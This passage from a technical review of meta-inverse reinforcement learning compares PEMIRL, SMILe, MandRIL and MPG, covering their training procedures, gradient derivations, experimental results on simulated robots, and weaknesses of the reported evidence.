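Given the samples, updating the encoder is ordinary supervised learning. The learner picks a context, runs the policy with it, and adjusts $\psi$ so that the encoder assigns that context a higher probability given the resulting trajectory.

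Updating the reward is harder. The policy's samples show where the current reward leads but not how the trajectories would change if the reward changed. Yu and colleagues therefore differentiate the exponential formula itself, which, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, compares one trajectory with the average over all of them. Their Lemma 2 then gives the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{m,\tau}\Big[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\Big(\sum_t \frac{\partial f_\theta(s_t,a_t,m)}{\partial\theta} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\sum_t \frac{\partial f_\theta(s'_t,a'_t,m)}{\partial\theta}\Big)\Big],$$

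where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are both samples from the policy under the same $m$. The update raises the reward along trajectories whose context the encoder recovers more easily than usual and lowers it along the rest. The estimate is unbiased if the policy is fully trained.

In the corridor, the gradient with respect to $g$ is $P(1-P)$ times the difference between the encoder's log-probabilities for a right and a wrong guess, where $P$ is the chance of going to the indicated end. At $P = 0.9$, with a calibrated encoder, the gradient is about 0.2, so $g$ grows. With the coin-toss encoder, the difference is zero, and so is the gradient. The information term therefore can't move training away from a completely uninformative encoder. It can only amplify a difference between contexts that already exists, though that difference can be small.

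### Replacing the unknown task distribution

Both updates require samples of $m$ from $p(m)$, which the learner doesn't know. PEMIRL instead draws a demonstration at random from the mixed set, passes it through the encoder, and samples $m$ from the distribution the encoder outputs. If the encoder is accurate, each task's context is sampled as often as the task occurs. Yu and colleagues say that this procedure approximates sampling from $p(m)$ when the reward and the encoder are trained to optimality, so during training the approximation is only as good as the current encoder.

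The substitution weakens the safeguard against an uninformative context. Suppose the encoder assigns every demonstration in the corridor to $m = 1$ with certainty. Every sampled context is then 1 and the encoder always recovers it, so the information term reaches zero, its maximum when $m$ is discrete. The reward that values both ends equally also satisfies the matching condition, so this useless solution is optimal on both criteria. This happens because the derivation treated $\log p(m)$ as a constant, but that term depends on the encoder once the encoder determines how often each context occurs.

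InfoGAIL doesn't have this problem, because it draws its codes from a known distribution. If its encoder gave code 2 a probability of zero, half of the codes drawn would still be 2, and the term would fall without limit. PEMIRL's updates treat the sampled contexts as given, so they push the encoder neither towards the useless solution nor away from it. The result therefore depends heavily on the encoder's initial parameters.

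### Meta-training

PEMIRL starts from the mixed set of demonstrations and repeats these steps until training converges:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations at random.
2. Pass the first batch through the encoder to get a batch of contexts.
3. Run the policy with each context, keeping $m$ fixed for the whole episode.
4. Update the encoder so that it recovers each context from the trajectory that the policy produced with it.
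5. Update the reward with the gradient from Lemma 2.
6. Update the reward again, this time as a classifier that distinguishes the policy's state-action pairs from those in the second batch. Each demonstration in the second batch comes with the context that the encoder infers from it.
7. Improve the policy by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy can move in each update.

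The printed algorithm trains the policy on $\log D_\theta$ alone. Lemma 1 requires $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$, so the algorithm's expression is probably a shorthand or a mistake.

The reward network has the same split as in the work of Fu and colleagues, with the context added to both parts:

$$f(s,a,s',m) = r(s,m) + \gamma h(s',m) - h(s,m).$$

Without the split, the network could learn "press east" for one context and "press west" for another.

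The experiments depart from the theory in several details. Yu and colleagues first train the encoder together with a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then keep the encoder and start PEMIRL with a fresh random policy. Imitation directly trains the encoder to identify the goal. In the corridor, a policy without a context can give the expert's first move a probability of only one half, while a policy that receives the destination can give it a probability close to 1. This early training creates the initial difference between contexts that the information term can't.

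They also add an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.01, which trains the policy to reproduce a demonstration when given its context. They report that this speeds up the policy's training. It may also protect the encoder, which learns from the policy's trajectories in step 4. The policy is random at first, so its trajectories are unrelated to $m$, and without the imitation loss these updates would train the encoder to treat trajectories as uninformative about the context.

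Lemma 1 gives the policy's unpredictability bonus a weight of 1. Yu and colleagues used 1 in a maze task and 0.1 in their other three environments. If 0.1 is the whole weight on the bonus, the policy in those three behaves as though every reward were ten times as large. A reward advantage of 2.2 would then make the agent go to the indicated end almost every time, when it should go there 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on the policy's samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the latest ones, so that it would not overfit to the current policy.

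### Meta-test

At meta-test time, the learner gets one demonstration of a new task. It passes the demonstration through the encoder, samples a context $\hat m$ from the output, and uses $f_\theta(s,a,\hat m)$ as the new task's reward. This takes almost no computation because the encoder is a small two-layer network and no parameters change.

If the learner then needs a policy, it can use its policy from meta-training, with $\hat m$ as the input, as long as the environment is the same. If the dynamics have changed, it has to train a new policy on the inferred reward by trial and error. In Yu and colleagues' two tests with altered dynamics, this took 5.4 million and 18 million simulation steps, about a fifth to a third more than training on the true reward. Inferring the reward is therefore a tiny part of the computation, and on a physical robot the trial and error would be the main obstacle.

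Sampling $\hat m$ reflects some of the encoder's uncertainty but does not use it well. If the encoder gives end A a probability of 0.9 and end B 0.1, one run in ten will train a policy to walk to B. Combining two demonstrations of the same task could do better. If both are walks to A and the encoder is calibrated at 90%, the odds in favour of A are 9 × 9 to 1, or about 99%. Yu and colleagues' procedure infers the context from one demonstration and does not combine several.

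### What the context comes to stand for

Task labels sort the demonstrations and also show which differences between them don't matter. Suppose that two lanes lead to each end of the corridor, one over grass and one over dirt, and that experts choose between them at random, so that the four kinds of walk are equally common. If $m$ has two values, the encoder can sort the walks by destination or by lane, and either way $m$ carries 0.693 nats of information about the walk.

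Both also satisfy the matching condition. If $m$ stands for the lane, a reward that strongly favours grass and values both ends equally explains all the walks over grass. Nothing in the objective favours the useful answer. If the encoder sorts walks by lane and a new expert walks over grass to A, the agent will keep to the grass but go to A only half the time. If $m$ is large enough to record both differences, the reward may include a preference for grass that the expert doesn't have.

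MandRIL can avoid this because it tests each adapted reward on other demonstrations of the same task, some of which will use the other lane. PEMIRL can't run that test because its demonstrations aren't labelled by task, and it explains each demonstration with a context inferred from that same demonstration. The problem probably didn't arise in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where the experts were trained policies whose rewards differed only in a goal position or a direction of travel. Human experts have habits as well as goals, and habits were part of what Li and colleagues wanted to find, since they aimed to separate driving styles.

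*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies PEMIRL's objective to taxi drivers, whose preferences nobody has recorded. Each driver responds to the density of other taxis, which depends on the drivers' preferences, so the learner also has to estimate the density for each context. It weights every demonstration by the probability that the encoder gives to that context. With two contexts and one month of trips in part of Queens, New York, the method raised average profit per driver by 2.8% over an earlier model but served 0.4% fewer passengers. The profit function depends on the inferred contexts, so the increase doesn't confirm that the two contexts match real differences between drivers.

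PEMIRL also assumes that the expert pursues one goal throughout a demonstration. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps one context for the whole episode but adds a second variable for the skill in use, which can change at each step. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the goal change at any step. It alternates between estimating which goal was active at each step and solving for each goal's reward. This method brings back two requirements of earlier ones, a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

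### One pass or many gradient steps

In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) divide meta-IRL into context-based methods such as PEMIRL and gradient-based methods such as MandRIL. They describe the gradient-based methods as adapting in one gradient step, although MandRIL performed best with many more.

| | MandRIL | PEMIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | Sorted by task | Mixed and unlabelled |
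| What changes for a new task | All the reward's parameters | Only the context variable |
| Computation to get the new reward | One planning problem per gradient step | One pass through the encoder |
| Source of the adaptation rule | The maximum-entropy gradient | Learned in meta-training |

The last row shows the most important difference. MandRIL's inner step adapts the reward directly to the new task's demonstrations. PEMIRL's encoder relies on what it learned from the training tasks, and nothing at meta-test checks its output. If the encoder infers the wrong task from a demonstration, the learner gets a reward for that task and no indication of the error. Comparing the demonstration with the behaviour of a policy trained on the inferred reward would be a simple check, but PEMIRL does not include it.

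The context variable also limits the rewards PEMIRL can infer. With a three-number context, the possible rewards for a new task form a three-dimensional family within all the rewards the network could represent. One demonstration can therefore be enough, since it only has to determine three numbers. But more demonstrations can't move the reward outside that family, whereas MandRIL can keep adjusting every parameter as demonstrations are added.

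One-pass inference can fail. On SpriteWorld, the two networks that used it did much worse than MandRIL, but they had to work from images of unfamiliar combinations of objects and were trained without an information term. Yu and colleagues' encoder received low-dimensional trajectories and had to extract little more than a position or a direction. Yu and colleagues did not run MandRIL, which can't handle continuous states, so their experiments don't show which approach would do better on the same problem.

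## When does inferring a reward work better than copying the behaviour?

An agent with one demonstration of a new task could copy the behaviour without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Experiments from 2019 suggest that copying does about as well as inferring the reward while the environment stays the same, at least if the learner can practise in it. Inferring the reward works better when the environment changes after the demonstration and the agent can practise in the new one.

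### One demonstration in an unchanged environment

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains with continuous states and actions:

- **Point-Maze.** A point mass moves around a barrier to a goal, whose position differs between tasks.
- **Ant.** A four-legged robot has to walk either forward or backward.
- **Sweeper.** A robot arm sweeps an object to a goal position.
- **Sawyer Pusher.** A simulated Sawyer robot arm pushes a mug to a goal position.

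Ant had only two tasks, while the other domains each had 100 for meta-training and 30 for testing. Yu and colleagues trained the expert policies on the true reward.

PEMIRL's developers knew of no earlier method for unlabelled demonstrations in domains like these, so they built their own baselines. Meta-IL (meta-imitation learning) uses an encoder like PEMIRL's to infer a context from one demonstration, and trains a policy to reproduce that demonstration given the context. Meta-InfoGAIL adds InfoGAIL's classifier, so its policy also learns by practising. The third is plain adversarial IRL (AIRL), trained on all the demonstrations pooled, without a context.

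In the first test, each agent received one demonstration of a test task and then ran the policy it already had, so PEMIRL's reward was not used after meta-training. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |
| AIRL | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
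| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

Meta-IL's lead over PEMIRL in Point-Maze is smaller than the variation between runs, and the two also perform about equally in Sawyer Pusher. PEMIRL does somewhat better in Sweeper, closing 89% of the gap between a random policy and the expert, compared with 82% for Meta-IL.

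On Ant, Meta-IL closes only 27% of the gap while PEMIRL and Meta-InfoGAIL each close about 90%, although Yu and colleagues call the three few-shot methods comparable. The likely reason is that a cloned policy learns only from states the expert visited. A mistake puts it in a state it has no data for, where it is likely to make another. If a walking policy makes one unrecoverable slip per thousand steps, it completes a run of 1,000 steps without a slip only 37% of the time. Meta-InfoGAIL and PEMIRL both practise during training and get a signal when their behaviour drifts away from the expert's. Since Meta-InfoGAIL did as well as PEMIRL, the advantage on Ant comes from practice and doesn't require a good reward.

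Fu and colleagues had found much the same for single tasks. With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL and GAIL (the imitation method behind InfoGAIL) had similar scores. On a simulated ant, AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359. On a half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

### A moved barrier and a disabled ant

The second pair of tests, which Yu and colleagues took from Fu and colleagues, changes the dynamics after the demonstration but keeps the goal the same. In the maze, the barrier moves from the left to the right, which blocks the demonstrated route. For the ant, two front legs shrink and stop working, so it must change its gait to walk. The table compares running the old policy with training a new one on the inferred reward.

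| What the agent used | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL's policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL's policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

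PEMIRL's own policy performs as badly as the others. That policy and PEMIRL's reward come from the same meta-training and encoder, so the gain of about 20 points in the maze comes from training a new policy on the reward.

A policy stores which action to take in each state, and those actions were right only under the old dynamics. In the maze, the copied policy still steers to the right, where the barrier now stands. For the ant, it still outputs joint movements suited to four working legs. Neither policy represents the purpose of its movements, so the agent has no basis for choosing different ones. PEMIRL's reward depends on the state and the context, so it rewards being near the goal or moving in the demonstrated direction, however the agent does so. The retrained ant turns its body to face the demonstrated direction and moves on its two healthy legs.

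When the dynamics change, a learned reward can fail just as a copied policy can, if the reward depends on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested this in small random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions. A reward that depended only on the state matched the true one and gave optimal behaviour after they replaced the transition probabilities. A reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than a random policy. However, restricting the reward to the state can reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same. On the half-cheetah, it cut AIRL's return from 1,840 to 892.

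The restriction also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. This is nearly true in these two tests, where the rewards mostly measure distance to a goal or distance travelled. An expert who also wants to save effort has a reward that depends on actions, and demonstrations under one set of dynamics may then be insufficient. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions that guarantee transfer. One expert can be enough for local changes in the dynamics, but the guarantee for arbitrary changes requires at least two experts who act under sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Its learner cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable first estimate,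 then asks for demonstrations under whichever dynamics will most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. PEMIRL's demonstrations all came from one set of dynamics, so its success in the maze depends on the state-only assumption.

### How strong the transfer evidence is

The comparison favours PEMIRL in one respect, because its new policy got millions of steps of practice in the altered environment while the copied policies got none. Meta-IL couldn't have used the practice, since it has no reward to learn from. That is a limitation of copying, but it means Meta-IL was nearly certain to do worse on this test. One reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper remarked that none of the baselines were properly equipped for the test. Another suspected that Meta-IL would adapt better if the dynamics had also varied during training.

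Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier was trained across tasks, but it still failed, which Yu and colleagues explain by saying that such a classifier ends up outputting one half everywhere. The classifier they describe also receives only a state and an action, not the context, so it gives a state and action the same score whatever goal the demonstration showed. A classifier that also received the context would have been a fairer comparison.

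The ant result is weaker evidence than the maze result. There are only two ant tasks, both in the training data, so the demonstration only has to show whether to go forward or backward. The experiment therefore does little to test whether the method can infer a new task's reward. The retrained ant also earned less than half of the expert's return. Having only one demonstration probably didn't cause this shortfall, because Fu and colleagues' single-task AIRL earned a similar fraction on the disabled ant, 130 compared with 316 for training on the true reward.

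The maze result also has a discrepancy. Yu and colleagues later varied the size of the context variable in the same altered maze and obtained these returns:

| Size of the context variable | Return |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10.58 |
| 3 | −14.13 |
| 5 | −15.41 |

They give 3 as the true size, but none of the three figures matches the −9.04 in the main results. They don't explain the difference between −9.04 and −14.13, which is about four times the variation between runs. At −9.04, PEMIRL closes 84% of the gap between the best copied policy and the expert, and at −14.13 it closes 62%. The ranking is the same either way, because every version beat the best baseline by at least 13 points.

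Removing the information term, which is meant to make behaviour reveal the context, lowered the return from −14.13 to −39.24. This suggests that the term is necessary, at least in this maze, although a reviewer had doubted it because the classifier already receives the context and benefits from using it. The return without the term is even lower than the −29.07 from AIRL's reward, which averages over all the goals, so the learned reward may have led the agent to the wrong places.

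Yu and colleagues also added random noise to every movement, because their theory assumes deterministic dynamics. With noise of standard deviation 1 cm per step in a 60 by 100 cm maze, PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL scored −30.58. The noise was mild, but the result shows that PEMIRL can tolerate small violations of the assumption.

PEMIRL needs a lot of interaction with the environment. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need about three days of nonstop trial and error to train a policy on PEMIRL's reward in the maze, and ten days for the ant. Meta-training took another 32 million steps in the maze domain, eight times as many as training one policy on the true reward. PEMIRL therefore saves demonstrations and the work of writing a reward, but it doesn't reduce the interaction needed.

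The evidence on continuous control also comes from very few environments. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a reward learned by a more sample-efficient version of AIRL can be used to retrain a policy after the dynamics change. It reuses the environments of Fu and colleagues, on the grounds that AIRL was the only earlier method shown to transfer this way in continuous control.

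### SMILe

SMILe, an imitation method by Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, trains a single policy that takes demonstrations of a task as input and then behaves like that task's expert. An encoder turns the demonstrations into a vector, the context $C$, that doesn't depend on their order. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, C)$ and a classifier $D(s,a,C)$ both receive this vector.

Let $\rho_\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits with a given context, and $\rho_E$ that of the expert for the same task. SMILe trains the policy to make

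$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a \mid C)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a \mid C)\big)$$

small on average over the training tasks. Behavioural cloning asks only that the policy choose the expert's actions in states the expert visited. This objective also requires the policy to spend its time in the same states as the expert, so it counts falling over as an error even if each separate action looked reasonable.

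The learner starts with demonstrations sorted by task and repeats these steps:

1. Pick some training tasks, run the policy in each of their environments with a context from that task, and store the results in a separate memory for each task.
2. Train the classifier and the encoder together to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from those in the same task's memory.
3. Improve the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from old data, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward.

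Only the classifier's training updates the encoder, and the policy uses the resulting representation. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this because the classifier trains on examples from both the expert and the policy, while the policy would have to learn about the context from its reward signal alone. The task labels serve the same purpose as PEMIRL's information term, because they let the classifier detect a policy that pursues another task's goal.

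Keeping old data makes the method "off-policy". Standard AIRL needs fresh trajectories after each policy update, which means collecting a lot of data when there are many tasks. Reusing old trajectories requires correction weights, which are hard to estimate. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues left them out, as earlier researchers had, and found no loss in performance.

SMILe can also learn from demonstrations that show only states. The classifier then receives a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. This matters for recordings of people or other robots, whose motor commands the learner can't see.

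### What SMILe can do with few demonstrations

In Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues' first experiment, a half-cheetah had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3. The training speeds were 0.1 apart, and the test speeds were halfway between them. The main baseline, Meta-BC, uses the same encoder and policy networks but trains them by behavioural cloning. They also tested Meta-DAgger, which runs the policy, asks an expert for the correct action in the states it reaches, and adds those actions to the training data. The table gives the average error in speed.

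| Demonstrations per training task | Meta-BC | SMILe | SMILe, states only | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every 20th step | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 | not tested |
| 16, every 20th step | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 | not tested |
| 64, every 20th step | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 | not tested |
| 64, every step | 0.340 | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.082 |

With four demonstrations, Meta-BC did worse than a policy that ignored them and always ran at 1.5, which would have an average error of 0.75. SMILe with four thinned-out demonstrations (200 recorded steps per task) did better than Meta-BC with 64 full ones (64,000 steps). Meta-DAgger was the most accurate, but it queried the expert many times, while SMILe never did. Meta-DAgger's error of 0.082 should be compared with SMILe's 0.118 in the last row, and the difference is smaller than the spread of either method's errors.

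In the second experiment, an ant had to reach a point on a circle of radius 2 around its starting position. There were 32 training targets and 16 test targets in between, and the ant received one demonstration of each test target. SMILe's ants came close to most of the targets with either kind of demonstration, and Meta-BC's rarely did. Meta-DAgger performed about as well as SMILe. The remaining experiments changed what the demonstration had to convey:

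| | Return of the walker | Walker's score relative to experts | Ant's correct choices | Ant made no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-BC | 1,290 | −0.40 | 50% | 0% |
| SMILe | 3,107 | 0.71 | 68% | 2% |
| SMILe, states only | 3,159 | 0.74 | 65% | 1% |
| Meta-DAgger | 2,404 | 0.28 | 67% | 14% |

The walker is a two-legged robot whose physical properties varied between tasks, with 50 versions used for training and 25 for testing. A relative score of 0 means the policy did no better than one trained only on the standard walker, and 1 means it matched an expert trained for that particular version. From one demonstration, SMILe's policy made up about 70% of the difference without any practice on the new walker. Meta-BC did worse than a policy that did not adapt. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues think Meta-DAgger fell behind because small errors in its actions made the walker tumble, while SMILe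 trains the policy directly to reach the states that an upright expert reaches.

This result partly confirms the reviewer's suspicion about Meta-IL. If the dynamics vary during training, a policy can learn to adapt to new ones. But SMILe's demonstration came from the new walker and so showed how to walk with it, whereas PEMIRL's came from the healthy ant and did not show how to move with two legs. Copying can therefore handle changed dynamics if someone can demonstrate the task under them, but otherwise the reward is needed.

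The last experiment tested whether the policy could combine several demonstrations. The ant saw two vectors of four numbers, one from each side of a hidden dividing plane, and had to walk to one of two places depending on their order. It had one to eight demonstrations from which to work out the plane. SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues regard this as a success.

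A reviewer of Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues' paper asked how well an ordinary linear classifier would do with the same examples. This can be estimated with a very simple rule that subtracts one demonstrated vector from the other and checks which order of the new pair fits this difference better. If the vectors are roughly normally distributed, the rule is right about 76% of the time after one demonstration and over 90% after eight. SMILe therefore falls well short of using all the information in its demonstrations. Meta-DAgger may have used that information better. If the 67% counts every episode, Meta-DAgger was right in 78% of the episodes in which it made a choice, compared with 69% for SMILe.

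The same reviewer called the cloning baseline weak, and another wanted a comparison with existing meta-IRL methods, but the published paper doesn't include one. Yu and colleagues also didn't test SMILe, which appeared at the same conference, so it is unknown how SMILe and PEMIRL would compare on the same tasks.

### Does SMILe infer a reward?

SMILe trains its policy on a reward, which raises the question of whether that reward could later train another policy, as PEMIRL's did in the altered maze. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes both SMILe and PEMIRL as recovering a reward and a policy for each task. But Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, who developed SMILe, write that methods like theirs recover only the policy, and that "imitation learning" would be a more accurate name.

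In AIRL, the classifier contains the policy's action probabilities as a separate term, and the remaining part is a function that can serve as a reward. SMILe's classifier is instead an unrestricted network that compares how often the expert and the policy visit a state-action pair. If the expert visits a pair twice as often as the policy, $D$ is 2/3 and the reward there is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Once the policy visits it as often as the expert does, $D$ falls to 1/2 and the reward to zero, so the reward reflects what the policy still has to correct.

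SMILe's classifier may still carry some signal at the end of training, because it compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. But that signal depends on which mistakes those policies made, and nothing in the classifier separates the expert's goal from the dynamics. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues didn't try to train a new policy on it. In the nearest test, Yu and colleagues tried to reuse Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier and failed in both altered environments, though that classifier also didn't take a context as input. SMILe is therefore best treated as a way to copy behaviour from few demonstrations, and a user who expects the dynamics to change needs a method like PEMIRL.

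### Few demonstrations and many variations

In 2026, Liu and Zhang compared ten methods, including PEMIRL, on nine harder tasks, in which a simulated agent had to navigate a maze, stack blocks or handle objects such as doors, drawers and levers. The learner had 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each of several related tasks. Starting positions varied in every task, and the table's position and the distracting objects around the target also varied in the object-handling tasks.

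PEMIRL succeeded in 11.0% of attempts on average, while a cloned policy that took a demonstration as input reached 40.7%, the best average among the earlier methods. Liu and Zhang conclude that with few demonstrations and much variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly.

PEMIRL did worse partly because of the setup. Liu and Zhang gave every method a fixed training budget, and PEMIRL had to use much of it to learn all the related tasks. The other methods started from a cloned policy, which PEMIRL couldn't do because its policy needs a context. Each object-handling task also had its own dynamics, while PEMIRL assumes that all tasks share them. These conditions are common in robotics, though, and someone who needs one new skill on a limited budget would be better off with the cloned policy.

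A learned reward can still be useful when demonstrations are few, since Liu and Zhang's own method learns one and averaged 81.2% in the experiment. The method combines a classifier trained on all the tasks with an estimate of how many steps the agent is from a state the expert would visit, and rewards the agent for getting closer. But the reward is learned alongside the policy it trains, and Liu and Zhang state that it can't train a new policy from scratch. If the robot or its surroundings later changed, as the ant's legs did, the learner would have to retrain the reward as well as the policy.

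## What must be available for training, and what can be dropped?

PEMIRL did badly in Liu and Zhang's comparison partly because it had to use its training budget on all the related tasks. It also can't be run without a simulator for those tasks. The table compares what each method needs, with demonstration counts taken from the experiments. MPG, in the last row, is Liu and Zhang's own method.

| Method | Task labels | Known dynamics | Running policies in the training tasks | Demonstrations of the new task | Practice in the new task |
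|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared average | Yes | Yes | No | 1 to 100 | No |
| MandRIL | Yes | Yes | No | 5 in the simulated houses | No |
| Meta-AIRL | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear, since it failed its harder test | Yes |
| PEMIRL | No | No | Yes | 1 | Only to train a new policy |
| SMILe | Yes | No | Yes | 1 to 8 | No |
| MPG | Yes | No | No | 2 to 25 | Yes |

Every method except MPG needs either the transition probabilities of the training tasks or the ability to run policies in them. The learner must determine which states its current policy visits, either by planning, as MandRIL does, or by running the policy, as PEMIRL does.

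The burden of simulating the training tasks depends on how they differ. Yu and colleagues assumed that their tasks differ only in the reward, so one simulator serves them all. SMILe's training walkers had 50 different bodies, and each body needed its own simulation. Liu and Zhang point out that recordings may exist of cleaning robots in many differently furnished rooms, but that rebuilding those rooms for a learner to practise in would be difficult.

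### Keeping the recordings and dropping the environments

MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL) uses recordings of related tasks but runs policies only in the new task. Its reward is the sum of a learned classifier that recognises expert behaviour and a learned estimate of how far the agent has strayed from it.

The classifier $d(\tau,s,a)$ receives a whole demonstration $\tau$ and one state-action pair. It estimates the probability that the pair comes from an expert on the demonstrated task. During training, pairs from the same task as the demonstration count as expert behaviour. Pairs from experts on other tasks count as non-expert, and so do pairs from the agent's own policy. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier:

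$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same task}}[\log d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{other tasks}}[\log(1-d)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-d)].$$

Liu and Zhang print this formula with $\log d$ and $\log(1-d)$ swapped and without the minus signs. This is probably a mistake, because the printed expression has no finite minimum, and maximising it would give high scores to non-expert behaviour.

PEMIRL has to run a policy on the training tasks to get behaviour to compare with the expert's. MPG does not need the training environments because it uses recordings of other experts as negative examples.

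This choice affects what the classifier rewards. If the three sources produce a given pair with frequencies $\rho_{\text{same}}$, $\rho_{\text{other}}$ and $\rho_\pi$, the best possible output is

$$d = \frac{\rho_{\text{same}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}+\rho_{\text{other}}+\rho_\pi}.$$

Suppose experts on every task lower the robot's gripper equally often and the agent's policy doesn't do so yet. The classifier then gives lowering the gripper a score of one half, and gives turning a lock, which only the lock expert does, a score close to 1. Its highest scores therefore go to behaviour specific to the task. A preference that all the experts share, such as keeping a distance from people, would score lower, although MandRIL's starting reward is meant to carry over that kind of knowledge.

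The training examples must also include the agent's own behaviour. DVD, an earlier method, trains a similar classifier on demonstrations alone and then uses it as a fixed reward. It averaged 14.6% success in Liu and Zhang's experiments, and they attribute this low success rate to policies exploiting the reward.

### Measuring the distance back to the expert

A classifier gives little guidance in states that no expert visits, because it scores nearly everything there close to zero. MPG's second part, the proximity function $p(s)$, therefore estimates how many steps the agent needs to get back to a state that an expert would visit. Despite its name, it measures distance, so it is 0 at expert states and increases with the number of steps.

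Computing this distance directly would mean running the policy from every state. Liu and Zhang instead make $p$ as large as possible on the states the policy visits, under two constraints:

$$p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta, \qquad p(s) = 0 \text{ at expert states}.$$

The inequality is a form of the triangle inequality. If the agent moved from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ in one step, then $s_t$ can't be more than one step farther from the expert than $s_{t+1}$ is. The constant $\zeta$, set to 0.001, is the length of one step.

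For example, suppose the agent has reached an expert state from state A by two routes, one through B and the other through C and D. The shorter route gives $p(A) \le 0.002$ and the longer one gives $p(A) \le 0.003$. Raising $p(A)$ as far as both limits allow gives 0.002, the length of the shorter route. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut. If a state has no recorded route to an expert state, no route limits that state's value, and it rises towards the maximum of 1.

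In practice, the constraints are penalties, so the learned function can violate them slightly. Because $p$ is capped at 1, it can distinguish distances only up to about 1,000 steps, while episodes in the maze experiment last up to 1,500.

The proximity function trains mainly on the few demonstrations of the new task, so its set of expert states would be small. To enlarge this set, MPG also treats a state from the agent's own experience as an expert state if the classifier scores it above 0.8 or 0.9. The related tasks affect the proximity function through this step. An overconfident classifier would therefore damage both parts of the reward, drawing the agent towards states that no expert would visit.

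The complete reward is

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big],$$

with $\lambda = 100$. Moving one step closer to the expert earns $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, and the classifier adds between 0 and 1 at every step. Over an episode, the proximity terms cancel as in potential-based shaping, so an agent gains nothing by wandering off and coming back. Liu and Zhang suggest that the term helps especially in block stacking, where dropping a block is hard to recover from. If recovery takes 100 steps, the drop costs 10 points.

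Before practice begins, the learner clones a policy from the demonstrations. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. Run the policy in the new task and store the transitions.
2. Update the classifier on the recordings and the new transitions.
3. Update the proximity function.
4. Improve the policy with PPO on the combined reward.

### What MPG achieved and what it needed

MPG averaged 81.2% success over nine tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the average from picking the best of nine earlier methods for each task.

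| Task | MPG | Best earlier method on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Block stacking | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Locking a door | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlocking a door | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Sliding a plate back | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Opening a door | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Pulling a lever | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 90.5% | 69.0% |

This comparison is strict because it uses the best earlier method for each task, and no single earlier method averaged more than 40.7%. However, the lead isn't reliable on every task. Each figure averages five training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for locking a door extends about 32 points either side of MPG's result.

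PEMIRL was the only meta-IRL method among the nine. Liu and Zhang gave it access to the training tasks' environments and doubled the width of its networks, since its one policy had to cover every task. They also had to remove one training task because its simulation kept becoming unstable, a problem that MPG avoids.

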